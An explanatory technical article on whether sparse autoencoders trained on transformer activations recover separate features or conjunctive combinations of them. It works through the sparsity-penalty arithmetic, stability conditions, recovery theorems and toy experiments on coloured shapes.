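# Do sparse autoencoders find separate features or combinations of features in transformer activations?

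## What does it mean for a sparse autoencoder to factorise an activation?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, often a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. It represents each activation, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a handful of active units from a large dictionary, and rebuilds the activation from those units. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for one property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. They still disagree about whether the units stand for single properties or combinations of them.

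### Activations, directions and superposition

A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token position it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input and adds its result back in. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Because every layer interacts with the stream through matrices, rotating the whole space and rotating the matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The individual entries therefore have no special status, and anyone looking for meaning in the residual stream has to look for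 directions, which usually involve many entries at once.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that properties do correspond to directions. In the form that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, an activation $x$ is approximately a weighted sum

$$x \approx \sum_j f_j\, w_j ,$$

where $f_j$ is the strength of property $j$ in the input and $w_j$ is its fixed direction. A property that the model represents is a feature; the units of an SAE go by a separate name, latents. The classic evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, add a reason to expect such structure: a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. They also ask for something more than directions, which they call decomposability.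 The meaning of one feature should not depend on the values of the others.

The hypothesis is useful even if it does not hold for every feature. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong version, that all features are linear directions, to be almost certainly false for transformer language models, but grants that directions approximate some features well. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that such a claim is definite only once someone has specified the model, the location within it, the definition of the feature and the dataset.

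A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these to store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then interfere somewhat, because each active feature has a small component along the directions of several others. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in tiny networks that were given five features to represent in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

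Superposition works as long as the features that share space rarely occur together. In the smallest case, Shi and colleagues put two features into one dimension, one as $+1$ and the other as $-1$, each present independently with probability $p$. A decoder with a threshold recovers both correctly except when they occur together and cancel to zero. For $p = 0.01$, that decoder explains about 99% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear decoder explains only half.

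### The autoencoder

If activations are sparse sums of more directions than there are dimensions, an analyst would like to run the sum backwards and recover the features from $x$ alone. An SAE is an attempt at this. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the standard version is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}} .$$

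The encoder computes one number per latent, and the ReLU function sets the negative ones to zero. The decoder multiplies each active latent by its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term is the L1 penalty, which measures the total activity of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The width of the SAE is its number of latents, usually many times the dimension of $x$. For example, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4.

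Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, whose average is the L0. A count gives no gradient to train on, so they use the L1 penalty instead. This is an imperfect substitute because it shrinks every activation towards zero, including those that should be large. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) also describes how scaling the encoder down and the decoder up by the same factor lowers the penalty without changing anything else. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at one.

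Later variants limit the count more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input, sets the others to zero, and needs no L1 penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the cap to a whole batch instead. With 4,096 activations and $k = 32$, it keeps the 131,072 largest values, regardless of how many come from each input. In the paper's experiments, some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch-wide cap, an approach that *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses. JumpReLU, proposed by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, learns a threshold $\theta$ for each latent. It sets values below $\theta$ to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. The training loss penalises the L0 directly, using an approximate gradient near the threshold.

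In a TopK SAE, whether a latent stays active depends on how strong the other latents are on the same input, so a latent for one property can drop out because a different property has changed. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) used a TopK SAE on GPT-4o and replaced TopK with a shared threshold after training, so that each latent could be computed independently of the others.

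### One object, two codes

Suppose an object has a colour, red or blue, and a shape, triangle or square. The model stores these four features along perpendicular unit directions, $r$, $b$, $t$ and $s$, so a red triangle gives the activation $r + t$. Two different SAEs, each with four latents, can reconstruct the activations for these objects without error.

| Object | Activation | Active latents, factorised code | Active latent, conjunctive code |
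|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | $r + t$ | "red", "triangle" | "red triangle" |
| Red square | $r + s$ | "red", "square" | "red square" |
| Blue triangle | $b + t$ | "blue", "triangle" | "blue triangle" |
| Blue square | $b + s$ | "blue", "square" | "blue square" |

In a factorised code, each property has its own latents, which respond in the same way whatever the other properties are. A conjunctive latent fires only when two or more properties are present together. The one-layer encoder can compute both kinds of latent. A "red" latent needs only the projection $r \cdot x$, which is 1 for red objects and 0 for blue ones. A "red triangle" latent can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(r \cdot x + t \cdot x - 1)$, which is 1 for the red triangle and 0 for the other three objects. It reconstructs the red triangle's activation perfectly if its decoder direction is $r + t$ (rescaled where directions must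 have length one).

Reconstruction error does not distinguish a factorised code, which has separate latents for colour and shape, from a conjunctive code, which has one latent for each combination. The conjunctive code needs only one active latent per object, while the factorised code needs two, so sparsity pressure can favour the conjunctive code. The factorised code needs fewer latents in total: 20 for ten colours and ten shapes, rather than 100. It can also represent a blue square using its "blue" and "square" latents even if none appeared in training, whereas the conjunctive code would have no latent for it. Dictionaries can also be uneven. For example, a general "red" latent might activate on every red shape except triangles, which is a case of feature absorption.

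Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, but it would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Success therefore can't be defined as good reconstruction from few latents.

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, uses an example of coloured shapes from a 1989 neuroscience paper by Thorpe to argue that "distributed representation" covers two different ideas, composition and superposition. In composition, an object is represented by several independent features, such as green and square. Thorpe's densest code uses superposition to represent all the coloured shapes with four on-off neurons, giving each object its own pattern. One drawback is that a linear readout cannot pick out most colours or shapes from this code. Olah notes that the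 code also treats each pair of colour and shape as a single item, which is unavoidable because superposition can only reach its maximum when features do not combine. Composition and superposition compete for the same activation patterns, and $m$ on-off neurons have only $2^m$ of them. If features combine freely, $m$ features use all the patterns, whereas there can be $2^m$ items if they never combine. Real networks can fall between these extremes because only a few features are active at a time and many combinations rarely occur.

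SAEs are usually trained to undo superposition. The conjunctive code in the table does that completely, since every latent has one clear meaning and no two share a direction, but it does not recover the composition. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the latents, would not reveal this failure. As Olah observes, a probe can predict "red" perfectly well from a code that has one unit per coloured shape and no "red" unit, by adding up the units for red shapes. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes a similar point about activations, where a classifier's success at separating the values of a concept does not guarantee that the concept has a consistent direction.

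### Which mixtures are errors?

A "mixed" unit may be polysemantic or conjunctive. A polysemantic unit responds to any one of several unrelated properties. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition is the usual explanation, though not the only possible one. Shi and colleagues note that if two features are at right angles to each other but rotated by 45 degrees relative to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features without any superposition. Unlike a polysemantic unit, a conjunctive latent does not fire when only one of its properties is present.

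Neuroscientists use a broader term, mixed selectivity, for neurons whose response depends on more than one task variable. The mixing is linear if the variables' effects add, and nonlinear otherwise. A conjunctive latent is an extreme case of nonlinear mixed selectivity. Polysemanticity is a looser term for responding to unrelated properties, regardless of how they interact.

The model itself also computes and uses some combinations. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, and in one of their wider dictionaries over a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as physics. The L1 penalty may have pushed the SAE to combine features that the transformer stores separately, or the transformer may really represent each pair as a single feature. They expected the second explanation to hold at least in part. If "the"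 and physics were separate features, the next-token scores would be the sum of a boost for words that follow "the" and a boost for words common in physics. A single feature for the pair might allow a sharper prediction. This argument suggests that such a feature would be useful, but doesn't show that it exists. Separate features would also favour physics nouns after "the" to some degree, because adding scores multiplies probabilities.

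Another reason for a model to compute combinations is to record which properties belong together. A scene with a red circle and a blue square activates "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", but that list doesn't show which colour goes with which shape. *Relational Composition* (2024) warns that a search for meaningful vectors may miss this kind of relational information. If a model does compute such combinations, a latent for "red circle" would correctly represent something in the model.

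So a combination counts as an SAE error only if it is absent from the model, and the evidence has to distinguish what the model represents from what the SAE adds. The latents alone cannot do this. Bricken and colleagues ran a useful control by training an SAE on the same transformer with its weights shuffled. They could make little sense of the resulting latents, except those for single tokens, so the original latents reflect more than the statistics of the text. The control does not show whether the SAE combined features that the trained model keeps separate. Another common test replaces the activation with its reconstruction and checks that the model behaves as before, but both codes in the table would pass. Shi and colleagues therefore list this kind of substitution separately from identification, which requires recovering the feature directions themselves.

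The difference matters to anyone who uses the latents. A monitor that watches a latent labelled "red" will miss every red square if the latent actually means "red triangle". Steering with this latent, which means adding its direction to the activation to change the model's behaviour, would push the output towards triangles as well as red. Someone who treats the dictionary as a list of the model's concepts would also count pairs that the model doesn't represent as single concepts.

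SAEs have done poorly at detection and steering. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations, and another in which prompting and finetuning both beat SAEs at steering. Conjunctive latents may not be the cause. Peng and colleagues attribute the detection result to information lost in the reconstruction, which would also hurt a perfectly factorised SAE. They recommend using SAEs instead to discover concepts that nobody had specified. But a researcher who has specified nothing in advance has no label to check a latent against, and could easily mistake a combination created by the SAE for a discovery.

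## Why can a sparsity penalty reward latents for combinations?

Both codes for coloured shapes reconstruct every object exactly, so their losses can differ only in the sparsity term. This difference is easy to calculate for simple objects.

### The cost of one object

Suppose objects have one of three colours and one of three shapes, and the model stores the six features as perpendicular unit vectors. A red triangle gives the activation $r + t$, the sum of the vectors for "red" and "triangle". A factorised code has six latents, one for each feature. The "red" and "triangle" latents each fire at strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. A conjunctive code has nine latents, one for each kind of object. The decoder direction for "red triangle" must have length one, so it is $(r+t)/\sqrt{2}$, and the latent must fire at strength $\sqrt{2}$ to reconstruct $r + t$. The L1 penalty is then $\sqrt{2} \approx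 1.41$, about 29% less, and the same holds for the other eight kinds of object.

The factorised code's penalty is the sum of the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, while the conjunctive code's penalty is only the length of the hypotenuse, which Pythagoras' theorem gives. More generally, no set of latents with unit-length directions can reconstruct an activation with a penalty below the activation's own length, and a single latent pointing in the activation's direction achieves that minimum.

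Assuming exact reconstruction slightly overstates the conjunctive code's advantage. With the loss given earlier, the L1 penalty shrinks each active latent by $\lambda/2$, which adds $\lambda^2/4$ to the squared error but reduces the penalty by $\lambda^2/2$. The loss therefore falls by $\lambda^2/4$ for each active latent. The factorised code has two active latents, one for the colour and one for the shape, while the conjunctive code has only one. The conjunctive code's advantage in the loss is therefore $(2-\sqrt{2})\lambda - \lambda^2/4$, which is still positive for any $\lambda$ small enough to leave the latents active.

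With $n$ properties of $v$ values each, the factorised code needs $nv$ latents and costs $n$ per object. The conjunctive code needs $v^n$ latents and costs $\sqrt{n}$. For three values per property:

| Properties | Latents, factorised | Latents, conjunctive | L1 cost, factorised | L1 cost, conjunctive | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 1.41 | 29% |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 3 | 1.73 | 42% |
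| 5 | 15 | 243 | 5 | 2.24 | 55% |
| 10 | 30 | 59,049 | 10 | 3.16 | 68% |

As the number of properties increases, the reduction in the sparsity penalty grows slowly, but the number of latents needed grows very fast. Having one latent for every combination is therefore plausible only for small groups of properties.

Other ways of enforcing sparsity change these figures but don't remove the effect. Under a direct L0 penalty, using one latent instead of two for a red triangle halves the penalty. A TopK SAE allows $k$ active latents on every input and doesn't reward using fewer, so a conjunctive latent helps only on inputs with more than $k$ features, where it lets the SAE include a feature it would otherwise leave out.

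### Whether a plain encoder can compute the code

As with "red triangle" earlier, a one-layer encoder can compute a latent for a pair of features. If each feature can also occur alone, the conjunctive code needs a latent for each of those cases too. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the strengths of two such features, each 0 or 1. Three latents are then enough:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

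The first latent fires when only feature 1 is present, the second when only feature 2 is present, and the third when both are, so at most one is active on any input. The negative weights are essential because without them all three latents would fire when both features are present, and the sparsity penalty would be no lower. The decoder directions are the two feature directions and their sum (with the third latent rescaled by $\sqrt{2}$), so a latent's encoder and decoder directions differ. An ordinary SAE allows this because it learns the encoder and decoder matrices separately.

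The conjunctive code can fail when features vary in strength. Before the ReLU, an encoder computes a weighted sum plus a constant, so its value halfway between two inputs is the average of its values at those inputs. A latent that is inactive for each feature alone at full strength must therefore also be inactive when both features are present at half strength. None of the three latents above is active on such an input, so the reconstruction is zero. Two separate latents, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, would both be active and could reconstruct it. The conjunctive code therefore works best when features are close to on or off, or when they occur together in fairly fixed proportions.

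### How often the features meet

Every object in the example has a colour and a shape, so latents for combinations lower the penalty on every input. Most pairs of features in text rarely occur together. Suppose two independent features, again at right angles, each fire on 5% of inputs. With separate latents, the average penalty is $0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1$ per input. Both features are present on 0.25% of inputs, where a third latent for the pair lowers the penalty by $2 - \sqrt{2} \approx 0.59$. The average reduction is about 0.0015 per input, or 1.5% of the penalty.

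If the two features are equally common, and feature 2 is present on a share $q$ of the inputs that contain feature 1, the saving is about $0.29q$. It ranges from practically nothing for features that almost never occur together to 29% for features that always do. Whether sparsity favours combinations therefore depends on the pair of features, and a trained dictionary could well be factorised for some properties and conjunctive for others.

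If the SAE has latents to spare, adding one for the pair lowers the loss even when the saving is only 1.5%. Otherwise, the latent for the pair must replace another latent.

Demian Till argued in 2024 that an SAE with enough latents should encode combinations of features instead of the features themselves, according to Dorrell (2026) in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*. Till's example shows how this can also happen in a narrow SAE. In it, a model has three features. The first two are common and often occur together, and the third is rare. An SAE with three latents could give one to each feature. But it could also learn "feature 1 alone", "feature 2 alone" and "both", which would leave no latent for feature 3 even though the model represents it.

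Whether this lowers the loss depends on the frequencies and on $\lambda$. Let every feature have strength 1 and let $\lambda = 0.1$. A latent for feature 3 lowers the loss by about 0.90 each time that feature occurs, because the SAE can't reconstruct the feature without it. A latent for the pair lowers the loss by about 0.056 each time the pair occurs. Using the latent for the pair therefore gives a lower loss if the pair is more than 16 times as common as feature 3. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the pair would have to be about 170 times as common. A weaker penalty thus makes the SAE more likely to keep latents for rare features, but it also allows more latents to be active on each input, and Till doubted that any setting avoids both problems.

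Adding a fourth latent would let the SAE pick up feature 3 if features 1 and 2 always had the same proportions when they occurred together. If the proportions vary, the SAE may use the new latent for a second version of the pair, such as one with more of feature 1. Till connected this to feature splitting. As researchers widen an SAE, they find clusters of latents with similar meanings and directions, and some of these could be different mixtures of the same few features.

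### The network that draws animals

A thought experiment from an online debate about SAEs takes this worry further. Imagine a transformer that draws whatever animal the user asks for. Its first thirty layers reduce the request to fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the animal from those numbers alone. An SAE trained on the later layers might well find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a wider one might find "fat giraffe". But the later layers don't use the concept of a giraffe. If someone set the fifty numbers by hand to describe a unicorn, those layers would draw one, even if the training data contained no unicorns.

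The arithmetic above supports the critic on this point. If all fifty variables are active at equal strength along perpendicular directions, the sparsity penalty is 50 with separate latents and about 7 with one latent per animal.

The critic also argued from this example that variables that are good for computing with, such as temperature and volume in physics, can take any combination of values and are often all active at once, whereas sparse variables tend to exclude one another. On this view, a method that searches for sparse variables would be biased against the ones the network computes with, and finding "giraffe" would show only that the activations still contain the information.

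The reply was that the drawing network does the same thing on every input, whereas a language model handles an enormous number of tasks and works on roughly one at a time. It doesn't need to represent combinations such as a tall animal in the subjunctive mood. A variable that is always active within its task is therefore still rare across the training data. The dictionary's limited width also discourages combinations, because it has to cover every task. An SAE might do better to describe animals with fifty latents that fire together than with a thousand latents for separate animals, because it could use the extra latents for other things.

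Another reason limited width favours single features is that they can be reused. If activations cluster around $y$, $z$ and $y + z$, two latents for $y$ and $z$ cover all three clusters, while a latent for $y + z$ covers only one.

The sparsity penalty rewards latents for combinations, but the limited width restricts how many the SAE can have. The reply therefore gives a good reason to expect something less extreme than one latent per animal, but it doesn't establish that the limit on width outweighs the penalty. The SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 has 16 million latents, enough for 16,000 tasks with a thousand latents each. Nobody knows how many tasks, in this sense, a language model has.

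### Which dictionaries are stable

Dorrell approaches the problem from the other end and asks what must be true of any dictionary that training could settle on. He drops the encoder and lets the code for each input take whatever non-negative values are best. The problem is then to choose the dictionary $W$, the codes $z^{[i]}$ and the bias $b$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_i\Big[\lVert W z^{[i]} + b - x^{[i]} \rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert z^{[i]} \rVert_1\Big], \qquad z^{[i]} \ge 0, \quad \lVert w_d \rVert_2 = 1 .$$

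A solution is a local optimum if no small change lowers this loss. Dorrell derives a condition that every local optimum must satisfy. Divide each latent's activity by its average over the data, $u_j = z_j / \mathrm{mean}(z_j)$, and let $\theta_{dj}$ be the angle between the decoder directions of latents $d$ and $j$. Then, for every latent $d$,

$$\big(1 - \cos\theta_{dj}\big)_{j} \;\in\; \text{convex hull}\,\big\{\, u^{[i]} : z_d^{[i]} = 0 \,\big\} .$$

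The left-hand side is a list of numbers between 0 and 2, one for each latent $j$, which records how far its direction is from that of $d$. The convex hull on the right contains all the weighted averages of the codes observed while $d$ is off. For a single pair of latents that are sometimes off together, the condition becomes

$$1 - \cos\theta_{dj} \;\le\; \max_{i:\, z_d^{[i]} = 0} u_j^{[i]} .$$

In words, latent $j$ must sometimes fire strongly enough while $d$ is off.

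The reason is that a latent's activation can't be negative. Suppose the direction of $j$ tilts slightly towards that of $d$, and $d$ fires a little less wherever $j$ fires to compensate. On inputs where $j$ fires and $d$ is already at zero, $d$ would have to go below zero. The only way to avoid this is to raise $d$ on every input and adjust the bias, which increases the L1 penalty everywhere. Inputs on which $j$ fires strongly without $d$ therefore keep the two latents from merging.

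Sparse independent features easily pass the pairwise test. If a latent is on for 5% of inputs, always at the same strength, then $u_j$ is 20 whenever it is on. Since $1 - \cos\theta$ never exceeds 2, a pair of such latents passes whatever the angle between them. The test depends on the range of activity and very little on how often two features occur together. Two features that occur together 99 times out of 100 still pass if each is on at most half the time and occasionally appears at full strength without the other. Yet a latent for that pair would save nearly the full 29% calculated earlier.

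Features in a hierarchy fail the pairwise condition unless their directions are identical. Every labrador is a dog, so "labrador" is always off when "dog" is off, which makes the right-hand side of the condition zero. Any dictionary with separate latents for "dog" and "labrador", each firing whenever its feature is present, can therefore lower its loss by a small change. The dictionary becomes stable if "dog" is replaced by a latent for each breed, which is feature splitting, or if "dog" stops firing on labradors, which is feature absorption. Both changes turn nested categories into mutually exclusive ones. Dorrell shows that mutually exclusive categories are stable when their directions are at right angles, as long as the input sometimes belongs to none of them. They are stable at any angles if the input belongs to none of them at least about half the time.

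The problem remains even if the dictionary has no "labrador" latent. Dorrell derives a similar condition on the reconstruction error, which requires an optimal dictionary with a "dog" latent to mix some of the labrador direction into that latent, even if the model stores the two at right angles. So a latent's direction can combine features even when its label is a single word. Feature splitting in real SAEs also doesn't show that the model lacks the general concept. If "base64" splits into "digits in base64" and "letters in base64" as the dictionary grows, the objective would cause that split whether or not the model has a general base64 feature.

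### One latent per ray

The condition above compares a dictionary with its close neighbours, but Dorrell also asks which dictionary is best overall when the number of latents is unlimited. If two latents with different directions are active on the same input, a new latent that points straight at that input could replace them and reconstruct it equally well with a lower L1 penalty, as "red triangle" did. The best solution therefore never has more than one latent active at a time.

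This doesn't always require a latent for every input. Inputs on the same ray from the bias $b$ differ only in strength and can share a latent, and those within a distance $\lambda$ of $b$ need none. For small $\lambda$, the best $b$ is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. The remaining inputs then need one latent for each ray they lie on. For example, data along a line lie on at most two rays from $b$, so two latents with opposite directions do as well as any larger number.

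Measured from their mean, the nine coloured shapes lie on nine different rays, so the best dictionary of unlimited width has one latent for each coloured shape, which is the conjunctive code. In this idealised setting, Till's claim is a theorem. A real SAE may be unable to learn this code at any width, because its encoder has to compute the latent activations from the input. For example, if the data include inputs with two features together at half strength and inputs with each feature alone at full strength, no single ReLU latent can fire on the combined inputs without also firing on some of the others.

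### The test on GPT-2

Dorrell checked the convex-hull condition on an existing SAE with 24,576 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on the residual stream of GPT-2 small just before layer 8. The training text was OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In a sample of 65,024 tokens, about 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of the tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs, again with no violations. Dorrell also tested sets of up to 100 latents jointly, though not exhaustively, and found no violations.

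To show that the condition can fail, he applied the same SAE to activations it had not been trained on. With the same text, he found 146 violating pairs at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and 3 at layer 10. He found none with other English text, but did find some with German and French Wikipedia and with computer code.

The violations were pairs of latents that became nested on the new data. For example, a latent for foreign words in English text fires nearly everywhere on French Wikipedia, including every time a latent for words like "as" fires. The second latent thus becomes a special case of the first, although the two are almost always active separately on the original text. On Python code, a latent for stray spaces in prose fires throughout the indentation, and a latent that normally responds to islands and beaches fires only within that indentation.

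The test is easy to pass because the pairwise condition depends on a maximum, so one token on which the narrower latent fires without the broader one can be enough. Dorrell derived the condition for dictionaries without an encoder, and it is necessary but not sufficient for a local optimum. The rarest latents, which are the most likely to be narrow combinations, fell below both cutoffs.

Both factorised and conjunctive codes can pass this test. A factorised code passes if its features are sparse and independent, and a conjunctive code passes because its latents exclude one another. The GPT-2 result is evidence that the theory describes real SAEs, since the theory rules out strictly nested latents, but it is not evidence that the latents are factorised. In practice, the failures on distant data are a warning that two latents that are separate on the training text can become nested on another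 kind of text.

### What the recovery theorems assume

Several theorems prove that sparse methods recover the true features, which seems to contradict all this. Research on sparse recovery, which began long before its use on language models, usually assumes some process that generates the data and then works out when a method finds its components. The recent theorems about SAEs do the same, and their assumptions mostly limit how features combine.

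Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study a simplified SAE that has no bias or L1 penalty and uses the same weights in the encoder and decoder. They prove that the best such SAE recovers the features exactly in the limit where the chance that any given feature is absent approaches 1, provided that no two feature directions form an acute angle. In that limit, an input that has any features almost certainly has only one, so there is nothing to combine. When features are absent less often, recovery can fail badly. In one of their examples, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the second and third point in opposite directions. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, ranking the strongest feature below the weakest. The condition on angles is also restrictive because, as Dorrell notes, a space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $2d$ such directions.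 For GPT-2 small the maximum is 1,536, far fewer than the number of latents in the SAE he tested.

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues allow several features per input and prove that their own training method, which adjusts each latent's bias to control how often it fires, recovers the features. They assume that each input has at most a small fixed number of features, that the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, and that no feature is too weak when present. They also assume that, of the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is well below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features. With 10,000 features, that means well below 1%. "Labrador" and "dog" violate this assumption because every input that contains "labrador" also contains "dog".

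The limit on co-occurrence also mattered when Chen and colleagues simulated 256 features in 48 dimensions, with three present at a time. The recovery rate dropped sharply as the share approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%. Even where the theorem applies, their definition counts a feature as recovered if the dictionary splits it into several parts that add up to its direction.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, use compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. They consider a network trained to classify inputs whose labels depend on a compressed linear mixture of the true features. If at most $k$ features are present at once, and any $2k$ of the feature directions in the mixture are linearly independent, the trained network preserves enough for the features to be recovered uniquely. Recovery is unique because two different codes with at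 most $k$ features each differ in at most $2k$ places. If both gave the same activation, the feature directions at those places would be linearly dependent.

This guarantee allows features to co-occur with any frequency, as long as at most $k$ are active at once, so it is the most relevant of the three to colour and shape. But it gives a unique code only for directions that are already known, and the dispute is about which directions the SAE will learn. In the earlier table of red and blue objects, the factorised dictionary satisfies the condition with $k = 2$ and the conjunctive dictionary satisfies it with $k = 1$, so both give every object a unique code. A dictionary with latents for "red", "triangle" and "red triangle" fails the condition for $k = 2$ because the third direction is the sum of the other two.

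Experiments in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) are consistent with this explanation. On synthetic data with few features per input, SAEs of the TopK family recovered 98.8% to 99.7% of the features. Recovery was much harder when features were often active together. The paper also proves that without enough sparsity, infinitely many solutions reconstruct the data well but don't recover the features.

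The theorems are sound, but they mostly apply when features rarely occur together. In that case $q$ is small, so a latent for a pair barely reduces the sparsity penalty. None of the theorems shows that an SAE will learn separate latents for "red" and "triangle" when most red things are triangles.

### Local and global optima

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from using "optimal" in two senses. A global optimum has the lowest loss of all possible dictionaries, while a local optimum has a lower loss than dictionaries close to it. Till's argument and the one-latent-per-ray result compare very different dictionaries and find that the conjunctive one has the lower loss. The convex-hull condition compares a dictionary with slightly altered versions of itself, and separate latents for sparse independent features can satisfy it. These findings are compatible. For the two features that coincide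 99 times out of 100, separate latents pass the pairwise test for a local optimum, although a dictionary with a latent for the pair would have a clearly lower loss.

A factorised code can be stable when every latent is in use but unstable when one is spare. Dorrell shows that an additional latent can lower the loss unless the reconstruction error on every input has length $\lambda$ or less. In his version of the loss, each active latent leaves an error of exactly $\lambda$ along its own direction. For a red triangle, the factorised code therefore leaves $\lambda$ along "red" and $\lambda$ along "triangle", which gives a total error of length $\sqrt{2}\lambda$. The error also exceeds $\lambda$ on any other input where two latents with different directions are active. In practice, the factorised code may persist anyway, because a ReLU latent that never fires receives no gradient and so can't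 learn the combination that would lower the loss.

Real SAEs are also far from unlimited in width. The 65,024 tokens sampled in the GPT-2 test would alone need more than the 24,576 available latents, unless many tokens shared a ray or lay close to the bias. Training uses far more data than that, so it must end in some compromise between reusable features and combinations that lower the sparsity penalty. That compromise depends on the starting point, the optimiser and the encoder as well as the loss, and these theorems don't determine it.

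## When the true features are known, do sparse autoencoders recover them?

With synthetic data, a researcher chooses the features, adds up their directions to make activations, trains an SAE on them and compares each latent with the true features. Such experiments can show whether the SAE learns reusable features, combinations of them or something in between, which the theorems leave open.

### Coloured shapes in two dimensions

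Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested Till's argument on very simple data. Each input had one feature from each of two pairs, which can stand for colour (red or blue) and shape (triangle or square). All four combinations were equally common. A small network learned to compress the four features into two numbers and recover them from those numbers, and Anders and colleagues trained SAEs on the two numbers. Because red and blue never occur together, the network stored them as opposite directions along one line. It stored triangle and square the same way, along a perpendicular line.

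In one version of the data, the two features on an input always had the same strength. Anders and colleagues trained five SAEs with the same settings on this version. All five learned directions that mixed colour with shape, and only one learned any true feature. In the other version, the two strengths varied independently. To the researchers' surprise, the SAEs learned the four diagonal directions, each halfway between a colour and a shape, even more cleanly, at almost every learning rate and penalty. A few runs found true features, but other runs with the same settings learned mixed ones and reached a lower loss.

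The setup favours combinations because it has four features and four combinations, so an SAE needs no more latents to represent the combinations than the features. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the true features when there are many colours and shapes, but did not test this.

They tested a remedy Till had proposed, an extra penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder directions. It didn't help, because the four diagonals are already as far apart as four directions in a plane can be, and rotating them would not lower the penalty. When the penalty used absolute values, some directions collapsed onto each other.

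### Was there a right answer to find?

A reader of the post objected that nothing in the data identified the intended features. A pair of perpendicular axes can be drawn at any angle in a plane, and the SAE receives only points in the plane. On this view, the SAE succeeded when it found four clean directions at 45 degrees to the intended ones.

The objection holds when the strengths are equal. Every red triangle then lies on the diagonal between red and triangle, and every other object lies on one of the other three diagonals, so four mutually exclusive features would produce exactly the same activations. Another commenter made this point, and Anders agreed that this dataset's true features were not the ones he had intended.

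An SAE can fail to recover colour and shape even when the data single them out. If the two features' strengths are independent and range evenly from 0 to 1, the points fill a square whose sides are parallel to the feature directions. A point's coordinates are independent along those directions but not along the diagonals, because a point far out along one diagonal is near a corner and must be close to zero on the other. However, the SAE's loss penalises total activity, not dependence between latents. For exact reconstruction, total activity averages 1.00 with latents along the feature directions and only 0.94 with latents along the diagonals. One commenter suggested a different explanation, that the data vary most along the diagonals, but a square has the same variance in every direction. An L0 penalty would not favour either set of latents, since both use two latents on almost every input.

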